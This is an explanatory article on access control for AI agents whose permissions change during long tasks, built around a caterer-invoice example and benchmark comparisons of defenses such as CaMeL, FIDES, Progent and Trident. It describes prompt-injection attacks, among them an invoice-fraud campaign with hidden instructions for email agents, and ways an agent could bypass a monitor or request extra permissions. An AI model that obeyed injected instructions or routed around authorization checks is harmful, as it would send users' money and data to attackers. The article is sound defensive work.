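# Permissions That Change During Long AI Agent Tasks

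## What changes when an agent's permissions change

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a tool call, which is a request to use one of them. The software runs the request and returns the result, and the model reads it and chooses again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly, as any request from a model that causes a system outside it to read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information, so the term covers both opening a file and making a bank transfer.

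A conventional application's possible steps are fixed in its code, so whoever installs it can work out in advance what access it needs, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, starts from this difference. The user states a goal and the agent picks the operations, so permission for one way of reaching the goal may not cover another. The survey gives three reasons why controlling an agent's access is hard. The plan is usually incomplete when the user hands over the task. Information the agent finds along the way should influence its choices without expanding its permissions. Work already under way in other agents or outside services can continue after the decision that allowed it no longer applies. An agent that runs for hours will therefore often need access that nobody could have listed at the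 start, and its operators may widen or narrow its permissions while it runs.

### An invoice from a caterer

Suppose the office manager of a small firm tells an assistant to deal with an invoice the caterer emailed. The assistant has to read the email, look up the caterer in the firm's vendor directory, pay the invoice, and reply. It can learn the payee, amount and bank account only by reading during the task, and some of what it reads comes from outside the firm.

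A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the manager's inbox or paying one vendor. A grant is a decision that gives the agent one or more permissions under stated conditions. Zhou and Zhang treat a grant as a loan of part of the user's own authority, within the organization's policy, so the manager cannot lend the assistant spending power the firm never gave her. An approval is a confirmation, by a person or a model acting in a person's place, that a particular action may go ahead or that the grant may be expanded.

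Giving an agent a permission is a separate decision from allowing a particular action. In *ToolFence* (2026), a design for authorizing tool calls, a model acting as judge can add a permission mid-task that covers a whole class of later calls. Before each call runs, the system still checks it against the permission's limits, the current stage of the work, the required evidence and the remaining budget. For example, it can be right to permit an assistant to pay catering vendors but wrong to let it send $1,200 to a particular account now.

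Outside services receive neither judgment. The bank receives only a credential, a token or key that it accepts as proof of a grant, and a credential can allow much more than the decision behind it. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that allows sending mail to anyone. The mail service can correctly validate that credential and still deliver the summary to Bob. Credentials also tend to stay valid for a long time. *AGENTCAP* (2026), another authorization design, starts from the observation that agents choose their tool calls while holding credentials that often last a whole session, so proposing an action also authorizes it.

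The usual remedy is a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs. The monitor in *DelegateGuard* (2026) creates an initial permission token from the user's task, lets an agent pass a narrower token to a helper, revokes a token together with everything derived from it, and permits or denies each proposed action. In the paper's words, "Model output is advisory; the monitor is authoritative," but this holds only for calls that pass through the monitor. An assistant that holds the bank token itself and can open its own network connection can pay without any check.

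### Why a permission is not the same as authority

An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, whether through its permissions, its credentials or other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the classic statement, using two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but if Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it. Karp (2026) gives a shorter example in a mailing-list exchange about permission and authority. If a person has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, the person has authority to make that update.

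Suppose the firm in the caterer's invoice example also runs a program that pays any invoice forwarded to it from an internal address. An assistant with permission to send mail then has authority to pay, even if it has no payment permission. If the firm revoked the assistant's payment permission during the task, the records would suggest to a reviewer that it could no longer pay, but it could still forward the invoice to the program.

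### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in data the agent reads, written to make it act against its user's wishes. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where developers can keep commands separate from stored values. He argues that developers may never remove the weakness entirely, because a model only predicts the next token, and that they should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can persuade to use its powers for them. Measured success rates are fairly low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading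 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which show no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after fifteen attempts on a more general test, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. Even if those 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which is high for an assistant that reads strangers' email all day and can transfer money.

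Attackers have already tried to create the caterer's situation. In October 2026, Sublime Security, an email-security company, reported on an invoice-fraud campaign that used prompt injection, placing instructions for email agents where human readers could not see them. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) recounts that the messages went mostly to financial controllers, with invoices of around $88,000, made-up reply chains and senders posing as the target firm's own executives.

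When permissions can grow during a task, an agent misled by prompt injection may misuse the permissions it has and may also ask for more, giving reasons that an attacker supplied. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly to the invoice, the assistant could do only what the caterer could do once it had opened the email, and the caterer cannot pay itself from the firm's account. That is safe, but the assistant cannot finish the task unless permission to pay comes from somewhere other than the email.

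### The set of allowed actions, A(t)

Let A(t) be the set of actions allowed at step t of the task. An action here is a concrete call with its details filled in, such as "pay $1,200 to the account ending 4471", and it belongs to A(t) if the permissions in force at step t, read against the facts as they stand at step t, allow it:

A(t) = { a : the permissions R(t), applied to the facts S(t), allow a }

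The definition includes both permissions and facts, and either can change. At the start of the caterer task, A(0) contains reading the inbox and searching the vendor directory, but not making payments. The set can then change in four ways.

- A rule widens it. The firm decided in advance that when the assistant has opened an invoice from a sender in the vendor directory, it may pay that vendor, at the account on file, up to $2,000. The assistant finds the caterer in the directory, and the payment enters A(t) without a question to anyone.
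- An approval widens it. The invoice turns out to be for $2,600, so the rule does not apply. The software asks the manager, she confirms, and A(t) gains that one payment. If she chooses "always allow", she creates a standing rule, and A(t) will be wider for later invoices too.
- Expiry or withdrawal narrows it. Her approval lasts an hour and the hour passes, or she hears that the caterer has billed twice and takes the approval back. Either way the payment leaves A(t).
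- The facts behind a rule change. While the assistant is drafting its reply, a colleague edits the caterer's bank details in the directory. The rule still refers to "the account on file". Payment to the old account has left A(t), and payment to the new one has entered it.

The fourth kind is the easiest to miss because R(t) stays the same. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control*, a US government introduction to rules that check properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances, presents it as an advantage that "access decisions can change between requests when attribute values change" without anyone rewriting the rules. This does help the firm, which doesn't have to edit the assistant's permissions whenever a supplier changes banks. But a log that records only grants and approvals will have no entry for the change in A(t), and everyone who can edit the vendor directory can now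 decide where the money goes, whether or not the firm thinks of them as administrators.

### Two principles from 1975

Changing permissions were a problem for system designers long before language models. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which security engineers still cite for its design principles, Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem "the dynamics of use". They thought it was relatively easy to design a system that expresses a fixed intention about who may access what, and much harder to design one in which running programs can request changes. Two of their principles apply directly to agents.

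Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or an error. Somebody can list those privileges for a payroll program before it runs, but nobody can do this for the assistant. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) says that, in general, one can determine how much authority is adequate only when someone makes a request, and that without this knowledge one has to give a program enough authority to do anything it might be asked to do. Credentials that cover a whole session are an example of such broad authority.

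Zhou and Zhang add that the smallest set of permissions depends on the plan as well as the goal. The assistant could match the invoice against a single directory entry, or it could send the firm's whole purchase ledger to an outside analysis service and match it there. The second plan may need every permission it includes, in which case a tool that trims unneeded permissions would cut nothing. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that its current grant covers, and ask for more only if it finds none. Each action in the plan must be in A(t) when the agent takes it. Because the agent may need to explore before it can compare plans, they suggest authorizing limited exploration first, which for the invoice means reading and searching but not paying.

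Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" is also ambiguous, since it could mean least permission or least authority. They show how much the two can differ with two Unix commands that copy a file. In the first, the user gives the copying program two file names, and the program needs access to every file the user might have named so that it can open them. In the second, the command shell opens the two files and passes only those to the program, which needs no other access. Similarly, a payment tool can accept any account number the assistant types, or it can accept an invoice reference and look up the account in the directory. The second design gives the assistant far less authority for the same job, but it relies more on the directory being correct.

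Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that designers should be skeptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of a check, because the system has to update whatever it remembered when authority changes. With agents, authority changes often and remembered results are common. A session credential, for example, is in effect the remembered result of an earlier check. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

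A monitor that checks every call may still not check every access. Zhou and Zhang observe that a single action by an agent can set off effects in other tools, helper agents and outside services. For example, the monitor checks the email the assistant sends but not the payment that the firm's invoice program then makes. Checks that are each correct can also produce a wrong result together. If the assistant passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to pay the invoice once, the monitor can approve both payments and the firm pays twice. To prevent this, the monitor has to keep a shared count of payments, and check what remains and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that two helpers cannot both claim the last payment.

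### Three ways a change goes wrong

Someone may change an agent's permissions without the authority to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who controls that access, and so on. For the invoice, one would check the payment, the bank details in the directory, the people who can edit those details, and whoever appoints those people. Zhou and Zhang's distinction between evidence and authority helps identify which changes need new permission. A trusted directory can settle which account belongs to a payee the manager has already permitted, but an email request to pay somebody else would need a wider permission, which the sender has no authority to grant.

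A check may go stale: the monitor approves a payment to the account on file, and the directory entry changes before the payment runs.

Withdrawing permission may also fail to stop an action already under way. If the manager takes back her approval after the bank has received the transfer request, A(t) shrinks at once, but canceling the assistant's credential does not cancel the transfer.

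## Deciding whether permissions should change during the task

The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to set the agent's permissions before it reads anything and keep them unchanged until the task ends, so that R(t) equals R(0). A(t) can still change, because the facts behind a rule can change, but no email can cause the system to grant a new permission. The other option is to let R(t) change as the agent learns what the task involves. The choice depends mainly on how many tasks need a permission nobody could have foreseen, and on how often a scheme that grants such permissions also grants them to an attacker.

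### The case for fixing permissions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data. A language model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. A data-flow policy blocks calls that depend on untrusted data in ways the policy doesn't allow. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival design and tests it against CaMeL, notes that a single blocked call ends the run.

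For the caterer's invoice, the program might read the email, extract the amount, look up the caterer's account in the vendor directory, pay the invoice and send a reply. Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to send the staff list. The model that wrote the program never reads that instruction, and no step of the program sends a staff list, so the protection does not depend on a model's ability to resist an attack.

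A fixed plan protects the choice of steps better than the values used in them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes agents that plan first and execute afterwards. It counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a call outside the plan or if the injection corrupts a value the plan uses. The caterer's email could still state the wrong amount, and the program would pay it unless a separate rule limited the payment.

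### The case against

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents in changing environments often have to revise both their plans and their permissions. It is a position paper and supports this claim with examples rather than experiments. In one, an agent has to plot last week's sales, but the billing service has moved to a new address and the one in the plan no longer works. An agent that sticks to its plan will repeat the failed call and never finish. In another, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing. The agent starts with permission to read the source code and run tests, then discovers that the crash happens only in production and that the evidence is in a log it doesn't have permission to read. It can't tell which other files it needs until it has read the log.

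Fixed rules about values can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the payment rule that CaMeL uses in one benchmark allows a transfer only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient may see all the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the email. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule allows the payment even if the agent takes the price from a web page where an attacker has inflated it.

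A fixed plan can contain branches, such as "if the call fails, look up the new address". Xiang and colleagues accept that branches handle a few expected failures. But nobody can list every error that debugging might turn up, and an attacker who controls the data a branch depends on can choose which branch runs.

Some of these examples need a new plan but no new permission. If the sales agent may read anything on the billing service, it can switch to the new address without asking anyone. A designer can often avoid changing permissions during the task by granting more at the start (all the logs, every repository, any vendor), but that gives up least privilege. Fixed permissions therefore lead to either unfinished tasks or excess authority, and a benchmark that counts only unfinished tasks will not measure the excess authority.

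Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their position has a drawback, because once outside data can influence permissions, the system has to tell a justified change from one that an attacker wants. They would use fixed rules wherever rules suffice. Where only a language model can judge whether a change fits the task, they would show it a short structured description of the change instead of the raw email or web page. Ambiguous requests should go back to the user, since even a perfect model cannot work out what a particular person means by "urgent" emails.

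### What each choice costs: the ReplanInject study

*Trident* measures both sides of this trade-off with ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. The researchers who wrote the benchmark also built one of the systems they tested on it, so the results may favor that system.

The 45 tasks cover banking (21), office work such as email and calendars (14), Slack (6) and travel (4). In 22 of them, the request specifies the action, but a condition or choice depends on what the agent reads, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In 18, what the agent reads determines which actions to take and how many. Three requests specify only where to look, and two specify everything and serve as controls. Each task has two attacker goals, and each goal has four styles of injected text, which makes 360 attacked runs and 45 clean ones. The researchers ran the whole set three times with each of four models (GPT-4.1,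 Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B). They tested CaMeL and FIDES only with GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they had limited credits.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data by trust level and blocks consequential calls that untrusted data has influenced. A released version can ask the user to approve a blocked call. Progent has a language model write a policy from the request and update it as tool results arrive. Trident lets permissions expand only within limits written before the agent reads anything, and refers other calls to the user.

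The researchers deliberately chose older models because developers train the newest ones to resist the kinds of injection used in such benchmarks, and researchers can't measure a defense's value using attacks that would fail without it. The attack figures are therefore useful for comparing defenses but are a poor guide to the risk with a current model. The researchers also assumed the worst case, in which the user grants every request.

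| Design | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 55.7% | 7.0% |
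| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped almost every attack but completed very few tasks. Even in clean runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 7.4% of tasks and FIDES 4.4%. Such low scores were almost inevitable because 43 of the benchmark's 45 tasks leave part of the plan to the content. Still, CaMeL's fixed plan does not explain all of its failures. It completed 116 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. In 574, the data-flow policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the second model failed to extract what the program needed. CaMeL was also tested with policies its developers had written for an older benchmark, so better policies and better extraction would probably let it complete more tasks.

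Progent completed 33.9% to 68.7% of attacked runs across the four models, and Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2%. They differed more on security. When the user approved every policy update, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, because the model that updates the policy reads the tool results that contain the injection. The researchers also calculated results for a careful user who rejects any request that shows the attacker's call. With this user, 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks on Progent still succeeded, because the attacker's call ran without such a request, while no attack succeeded against Trident or against FIDES with approvals. Attacks designed against Trident reached a 10.0% success rate with GPT-4.1 when the user granted everything, but none succeeded with the careful user.

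With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals beat Trident by 75.2% to 64.4%. Its lead came entirely from the 18 tasks where the actions to take depend on the content, and on those it asked the user for approval about twice per run. On the other 27 tasks, FIDES scored 88.6% and Trident 89.5%. If the user would answer only one request per run, Trident was slightly ahead, at 57.3% to 54.7%. The two also differ in what an approval can let through. In 90% of FIDES's runs with Sonnet 4.5, the planning model read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's judgment was the only check. A firm with attentive users and few tasks might reasonably prefer FIDES, while one whose staff approve requests by habit would want a limit that no approval can exceed.

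Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per task, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for the undefended agent. The difference is small next to a mistaken payment but could matter to a firm that processes thousands of emails a day.

### Why older benchmarks hid the cost

The first good results reported for most of these designs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024 with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. Researchers have used two methods to count the tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle.

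*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found 6 tasks that need dynamic planning, meaning the agent cannot plan its steps from the request alone. Xiang and colleagues cite the same 6 as the tasks that need replanning or a policy update. A request to pay the bill in a named file is not among them, because the agent can predict that it will read the file and then send money, even though it does not yet know the amount.

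Costa and colleagues use a broader test. Let D be the set of possible starting states of the user's mailbox, files and accounts, and let T(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the starting state is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to T(d) for every d in D:

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise, the task is data-dependent. This applies to 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. *Trident* reports 20 data-dependent tasks in total.

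Both counts can be right. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if there is one. The task is data-dependent because the right sequence of actions depends on what the emails contain, but a programmer could still write it in advance with one branch. Tasks like this may account for much of the difference between the counts of 6 and 20.

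At least 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks suit a fixed plan, so a design can score well overall while failing the rest. Some of the loss still shows in the overall results. *Trident* reports that CaMeL, run with GPT-4.1, completed 42.3% of tasks when there was no attack, about half the undefended agent's 82.5%. On the 20 data-dependent tasks, CaMeL and FIDES without approvals completed 13.7% to 21.9% of attacked runs, compared with 52.7% to 64.4% for Trident.

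Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require replanning. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan at the start, completed none of them with any of four models, while a GPT-4o agent with no defense completed 53.3%. Fixing the permissions can block nearly as many tasks as fixing the plan. Tool Filter, a simpler defense, lets the agent replan freely but chooses the available tools from the initial request. It completed only 8.3% of the tasks with GPT-4o, usually because it had removed tools that became necessary later.

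Letting permissions change did not guarantee success either. Progent completed only 3.3% to 25.0% of the AgentDyn tasks. It had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. The tests did not measure whether user approvals would have helped, because Li and colleagues instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. FIDES needed such approvals to succeed on ReplanInject.

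Another approach is to let the agent replan freely and train the model to ignore injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.6-27B model trained this way completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, the same number as before. In one task, the user asked it to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and buy another pair for up to $100 if the rating was below 4.0. The rating was 3.2, so the model bought a better-rated pair for $80.49. This suggests that such training need not harm replanning, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do when an injection succeeds.

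### Permissions computed for each task

Permissions can be fixed at the start of a task and still differ between tasks. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a scheme that derives a separate set of permissions from each task's description. The scheme grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the others.

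The data were 600 synthetic requests at a fictional company with six departments. Each request was labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The evaluation measures exposure by weighting each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent holding all 15 scores 31.

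Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of that exposure, and adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%. The measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a scheme that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined scheme left 23 of the 100 test tasks without at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a scheme fit for deployment should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and have a precision of at least 0.90, where precision is roughly the share of granted permissions that the task needs. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, working from six examples, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission, but it gave unneeded permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at the same thresholds.

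The rules about combinations did not reduce exposure any further when the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

All 600 requests were harmless, so the evaluation does not measure how the scheme behaves under attack. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much when an attacker has influenced the task description it reads. The most useful result for choosing between fixed and changing permissions is that 23% of the requests would have started without a permission they needed, even though someone could label each request's needs in advance. A scheme of this kind needs a way to add permissions later, or a person to deal with the tasks that fail.

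### Sorting tasks before they start

A designer can do much of the sorting from the wording of the request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests that specify the action and all its details, those that specify the action but leave details to the content the agent reads, and those that leave the action itself open. It found that attacks generally succeed more often when the request leaves the action open. ReplanInject distinguishes requests that at least name a source, a subject or an account from those that say only where to look. Together, these distinctions suggest the following procedure.

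1. List the actions the task could involve. Beside each detail, such as a recipient, an amount or a file, note whether it will come from the request, from a record that outsiders cannot edit, or from content that outsiders can write.
2. If the request supplies every action and detail, fix the permissions at the start. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" is a request of this kind.
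3. If the request names the action but the content supplies a detail or settles a condition, the permissions can usually stay fixed. The rule should state where each detail may come from and cap the ones that only outsiders can supply. The firm's $2,000 rule for vendors in its directory does both.
4. If the content decides which actions to take, plan for permissions to change or for the user to approve individual calls, and set outer limits before the agent reads anything. These are the hardest tasks to do both safely and well. On the 18 ReplanInject tasks of this kind, Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs, and when the user granted every request, tasks where the content chose the actions produced 148 of the 175 successful attacks.
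5. If the request says only where to look, as in "do what this email says", let the agent read and report back, and ask the user to name the actions. No policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote. On such tasks 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user granted everything.

No one can predict failures like the retired billing service from the wording of a request, so a task with fixed permissions also needs a fallback for when a step fails. Stopping to ask the user will often be enough.

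The office manager's instruction to "deal with" the caterer's invoice belongs under step 4 because the email may contain other requests. If she instead writes "pay the caterer's invoice, up to $2,000, to the account on file", the instruction belongs under step 3, and the assistant can finish with the permissions it started with unless the bill exceeds $2,000.

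## Choosing between permissions that only shrink and permissions that can be restored

A designer who lets permissions change during a task has to decide whether the assistant can regain a permission after losing it. The assistant could start with every permission the task might need and permanently give up each one when it has finished with it. Or it could receive each permission when needed, lose it afterwards, and receive it again if it needs it later. Operating systems offer both arrangements, and programmers have made instructive mistakes with each.

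### Definitions

A scheme is shrink-only if no step adds an action to the allowed set:

A(t+1) ⊆ A(t) for every step t

Everything the agent may ever do is then in A(0), so a reviewer who has examined the starting set has no later grants to examine. In a revocable scheme A(t) can rise and fall, and the designer promises only that it stays under a ceiling C, set before the task:

A(t) ⊆ C for every step t

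A shrink-only scheme also meets this condition, with A(0) as its ceiling. Two schemes with the same ceiling can still carry very different risks, because C limits what the agent may do but not when it may do it.

A scheme that never adds a permission can still fail to be shrink-only, because a colleague's edit to the caterer's bank details can add a payment to A(t). To prevent this, the permission has to contain the account number itself, or the monitor has to copy the relevant facts when the task begins. Most of the mechanisms described below control only R(t).

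The word "monotonic" is confusing because papers define it differently, and a reviewer should check the formula each one uses. Papers on agents often use it for schemes in which permissions only shrink. In the classical theory of access control, it means the reverse. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, use it for systems in which nobody can delete a right, so rights only accumulate. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, call a policy monotone if it never exceeds a fixed outer policy, even if it grows and shrinks within that limit.

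### The caterer's invoice in six steps

Suppose the assistant reads the caterer's email, looks up the caterer in the vendor directory, pays the invoice, sends a reply, reads the caterer's answer and sends a final message. The task needs four permissions: read, look up, pay and send. One rough measure of exposure is the permission-step, meaning one permission held for one step.

| Step | Action | Fixed permissions | Each dropped after its last use | Each granted only when needed |
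|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | all four | all four | read |
| 2 | Look up | all four | all four | look up |
| 3 | Pay | all four | read, pay, send | pay |
| 4 | Send | all four | read, send | send |
| 5 | Read | all four | read, send | read |
| 6 | Send | all four | send | send |
| Permission-steps | | 24 | 16 | 6 |

Dropping permissions after their last use cuts the total by a third, and granting them only when needed cuts it by three quarters, but when the assistant holds each permission matters more than the total. The email at step 1 is the first text from outside the firm. Under the shrink-only scheme, the assistant still holds all four permissions at that point because it has yet to use three of them. Its next call could be a payment to an attacker instead of a directory lookup, so the scheme protects the firm's money from that email no better than fixed permissions do.

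At step 5, the shrink-only scheme becomes the safer one. The assistant gave up the payment permission after step 3, so nothing in the caterer's second message can lead to a payment. A shrink-only scheme prevents misuse of a permission after its last use, and granting on demand does so before the first use.

The count also gives a directory lookup the same weight as a payment. A reviewer can weight permissions by risk, as Noyan did, or count only the dangerous one. The payment permission is active for six steps under the fixed scheme, three under the shrink-only scheme and one if the system grants it on demand.

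### One-way restrictions in operating systems

OpenBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, has a call named pledge that a program can use to limit itself. According to its manual page, *PLEDGE(2)*, the call divides the system's functions into about three dozen groups.

1. The program starts with its user's ordinary powers and does its setting up, such as opening the files it needs.
2. It calls pledge with a list of the groups it will still need, which OpenBSD calls promises. Every other group becomes unavailable.
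3. Later calls can shorten the list. A call that tries to lengthen it fails.
4. If the program attempts something outside the list, the kernel kills it.

Killing the program is reasonable when its author knows exactly what it should do, because any violation then points to a bug or an attack. An agent that makes a forbidden call has often just guessed wrong, and an error message would let it try something else. Pledge has an optional promise that makes forbidden calls return an error instead of killing the program. But under this promise, the kernel also ignores requests for more promises while reporting success, so an agent that asked for a permission back would keep planning as if it had regained it.

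The restriction also has gaps that matter for agents. According to the manual, if a program starts another program, the new one runs without any pledge until it makes its own, unless the parent set promises for it in advance. One of the promises also lets a process receive open files from other processes. A process with this promise that can no longer open files itself can still read one that a helper passes to it, so its authority can grow while its list of promises stays the same.

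A companion call, *unveil*, controls which files a program can see. According to OpenBSD's manual page, the first call hides the whole file system except one named path, and further calls can reveal more paths until the program locks the list. Permissions therefore become shrink-only when the list is locked, which OpenBSD strongly recommends. A newly started program begins without these limits. The system also identifies ordinary files by name, so if someone replaces a permitted file, the program can open the replacement. A rule that refers to "the account on file" has the same weakness.

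Linux's seccomp mechanism lets a program install a filter that the kernel runs on every request the program makes to it. The program can add filters but never remove them, and when filters disagree, the kernel applies the most restrictive result. Child processes inherit the filters, which stay in force when the process starts a different program, so they are harder to escape than an ordinary pledge. A filter can check the type of request and its raw arguments but not a file name stored elsewhere in memory, so it suits rules about kinds of operation better than rules about particular files.

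Before an ordinary Linux program can install a filter, it must set a flag called no_new_privs, which it can never clear. From then on, any program it starts that would normally run with higher privileges runs without them. Without the flag, a user could start a privileged program under a filter that blocks the call that program uses to give up its privileges. Taking an ability away from a program can make it more dangerous, as happened with the mail server sendmail.

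Capsicum, in FreeBSD, restricts the names a process can use instead of the operations it can perform. A process enters capability mode with one call and can never leave it, and its children start in the same mode. In this mode, it can no longer open anything by a global name, such as a file path or a network address. It can use only the files, directories and connections it already holds or receives from another process. It can reduce its rights over each of them, for example from reading and writing to reading alone, but it cannot increase them. It may still be able to gain more access by asking a helper process, and the protection then depends on which requests the helper grants.

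Macaroons apply the one-way idea to credentials. A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict but no holder can extend, a format that researchers at Google proposed in 2014. Let K be a secret key known only to the service, and let H be a keyed hash, a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The service issues a token with an identifier and a tag:

tag(0) = H(K, identifier)

A holder who wants to restrict the token to payments to the caterer adds that restriction and computes a new tag from the old one. The next holder might add a limit of $2,000:

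tag(1) = H(tag(0), "payee is the caterer")

tag(2) = H(tag(1), "at most $2,000")

Each holder passes on only the identifier, the restrictions and the newest tag. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain, and it accepts the token if the last tag matches and every restriction holds. Someone who has tag(2) can add a third restriction, but to remove the $2,000 limit they would need tag(1), which they cannot work out from tag(2).

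The restriction binds only people and programs that never had the wider token. If the assistant keeps tag(0) in its context, a notes file or a log, it has given up no permissions. The monitor should therefore keep the wide token and give the assistant narrow ones. But a monitor that keeps tag(0) can issue another payment token at any time, so the system as a whole can restore permissions even though each token can only narrow. Narrowing at every handover can also stop agents from completing tasks. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *MASDRIFT* (2026), passing an ever-narrower policy down a chain of agents cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

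### What went wrong when programs could regain privileges

Unix has long had programs that can give up a privilege and take it back. A set-user-ID program runs with the powers of the user who owns the program file instead of those of the user who started it. The owner is often root, the administrator who can do anything. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, 2008) gives the example of a game with a shared high-score file. Players must not be able to edit the file directly, so the game briefly takes on the identity of the file's owner, records the score and switches back.

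*Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) explains how a Unix process can drop a privilege temporarily or permanently. Each process has three user IDs. The real ID identifies who started the process, the effective ID is used for most access checks, and the saved ID stores an ID the process can switch back to. To drop a privilege temporarily, a process removes the privileged ID from the effective slot but keeps it in the saved slot. To drop it permanently, the process removes the privileged ID from all three slots.

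A temporary drop limits the damage from a programming mistake, such as deleting the wrong file, because the kernel refuses the deletion while the effective ID is an ordinary user's. It does little against an attacker who has taken control of the process, since the attacker can restore the saved ID just as the program could. Similarly, if an agent can regain a permission just by asking, dropping it protects against the agent's mistakes but does little against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the agent's next calls can make it ask for the permission back.

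Chen and colleagues analyze two failures in sendmail. In one, version 8.10.1 started as root so that it could write to the mail queue, then tried to drop root permanently before acting on a user's instructions. It used a call that changes all three of a process's user IDs if the process has a particular privilege, and only the effective ID otherwise. A bug in older Linux kernels let the person who started sendmail remove that privilege. The call then left root in the saved ID but reported success, so anyone who later took over sendmail could become root. The fixes were a corrected kernel and a different call that sets each ID explicitly.

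The other failure arose when the developers reduced sendmail's privileges. From version 8.12.0, sendmail no longer ran as root and instead used a special group that was allowed to write to the queue. It tried to give up that group with the group version of the same call. Because sendmail was no longer root, the call changed only the effective group and left the special group in the saved slot.

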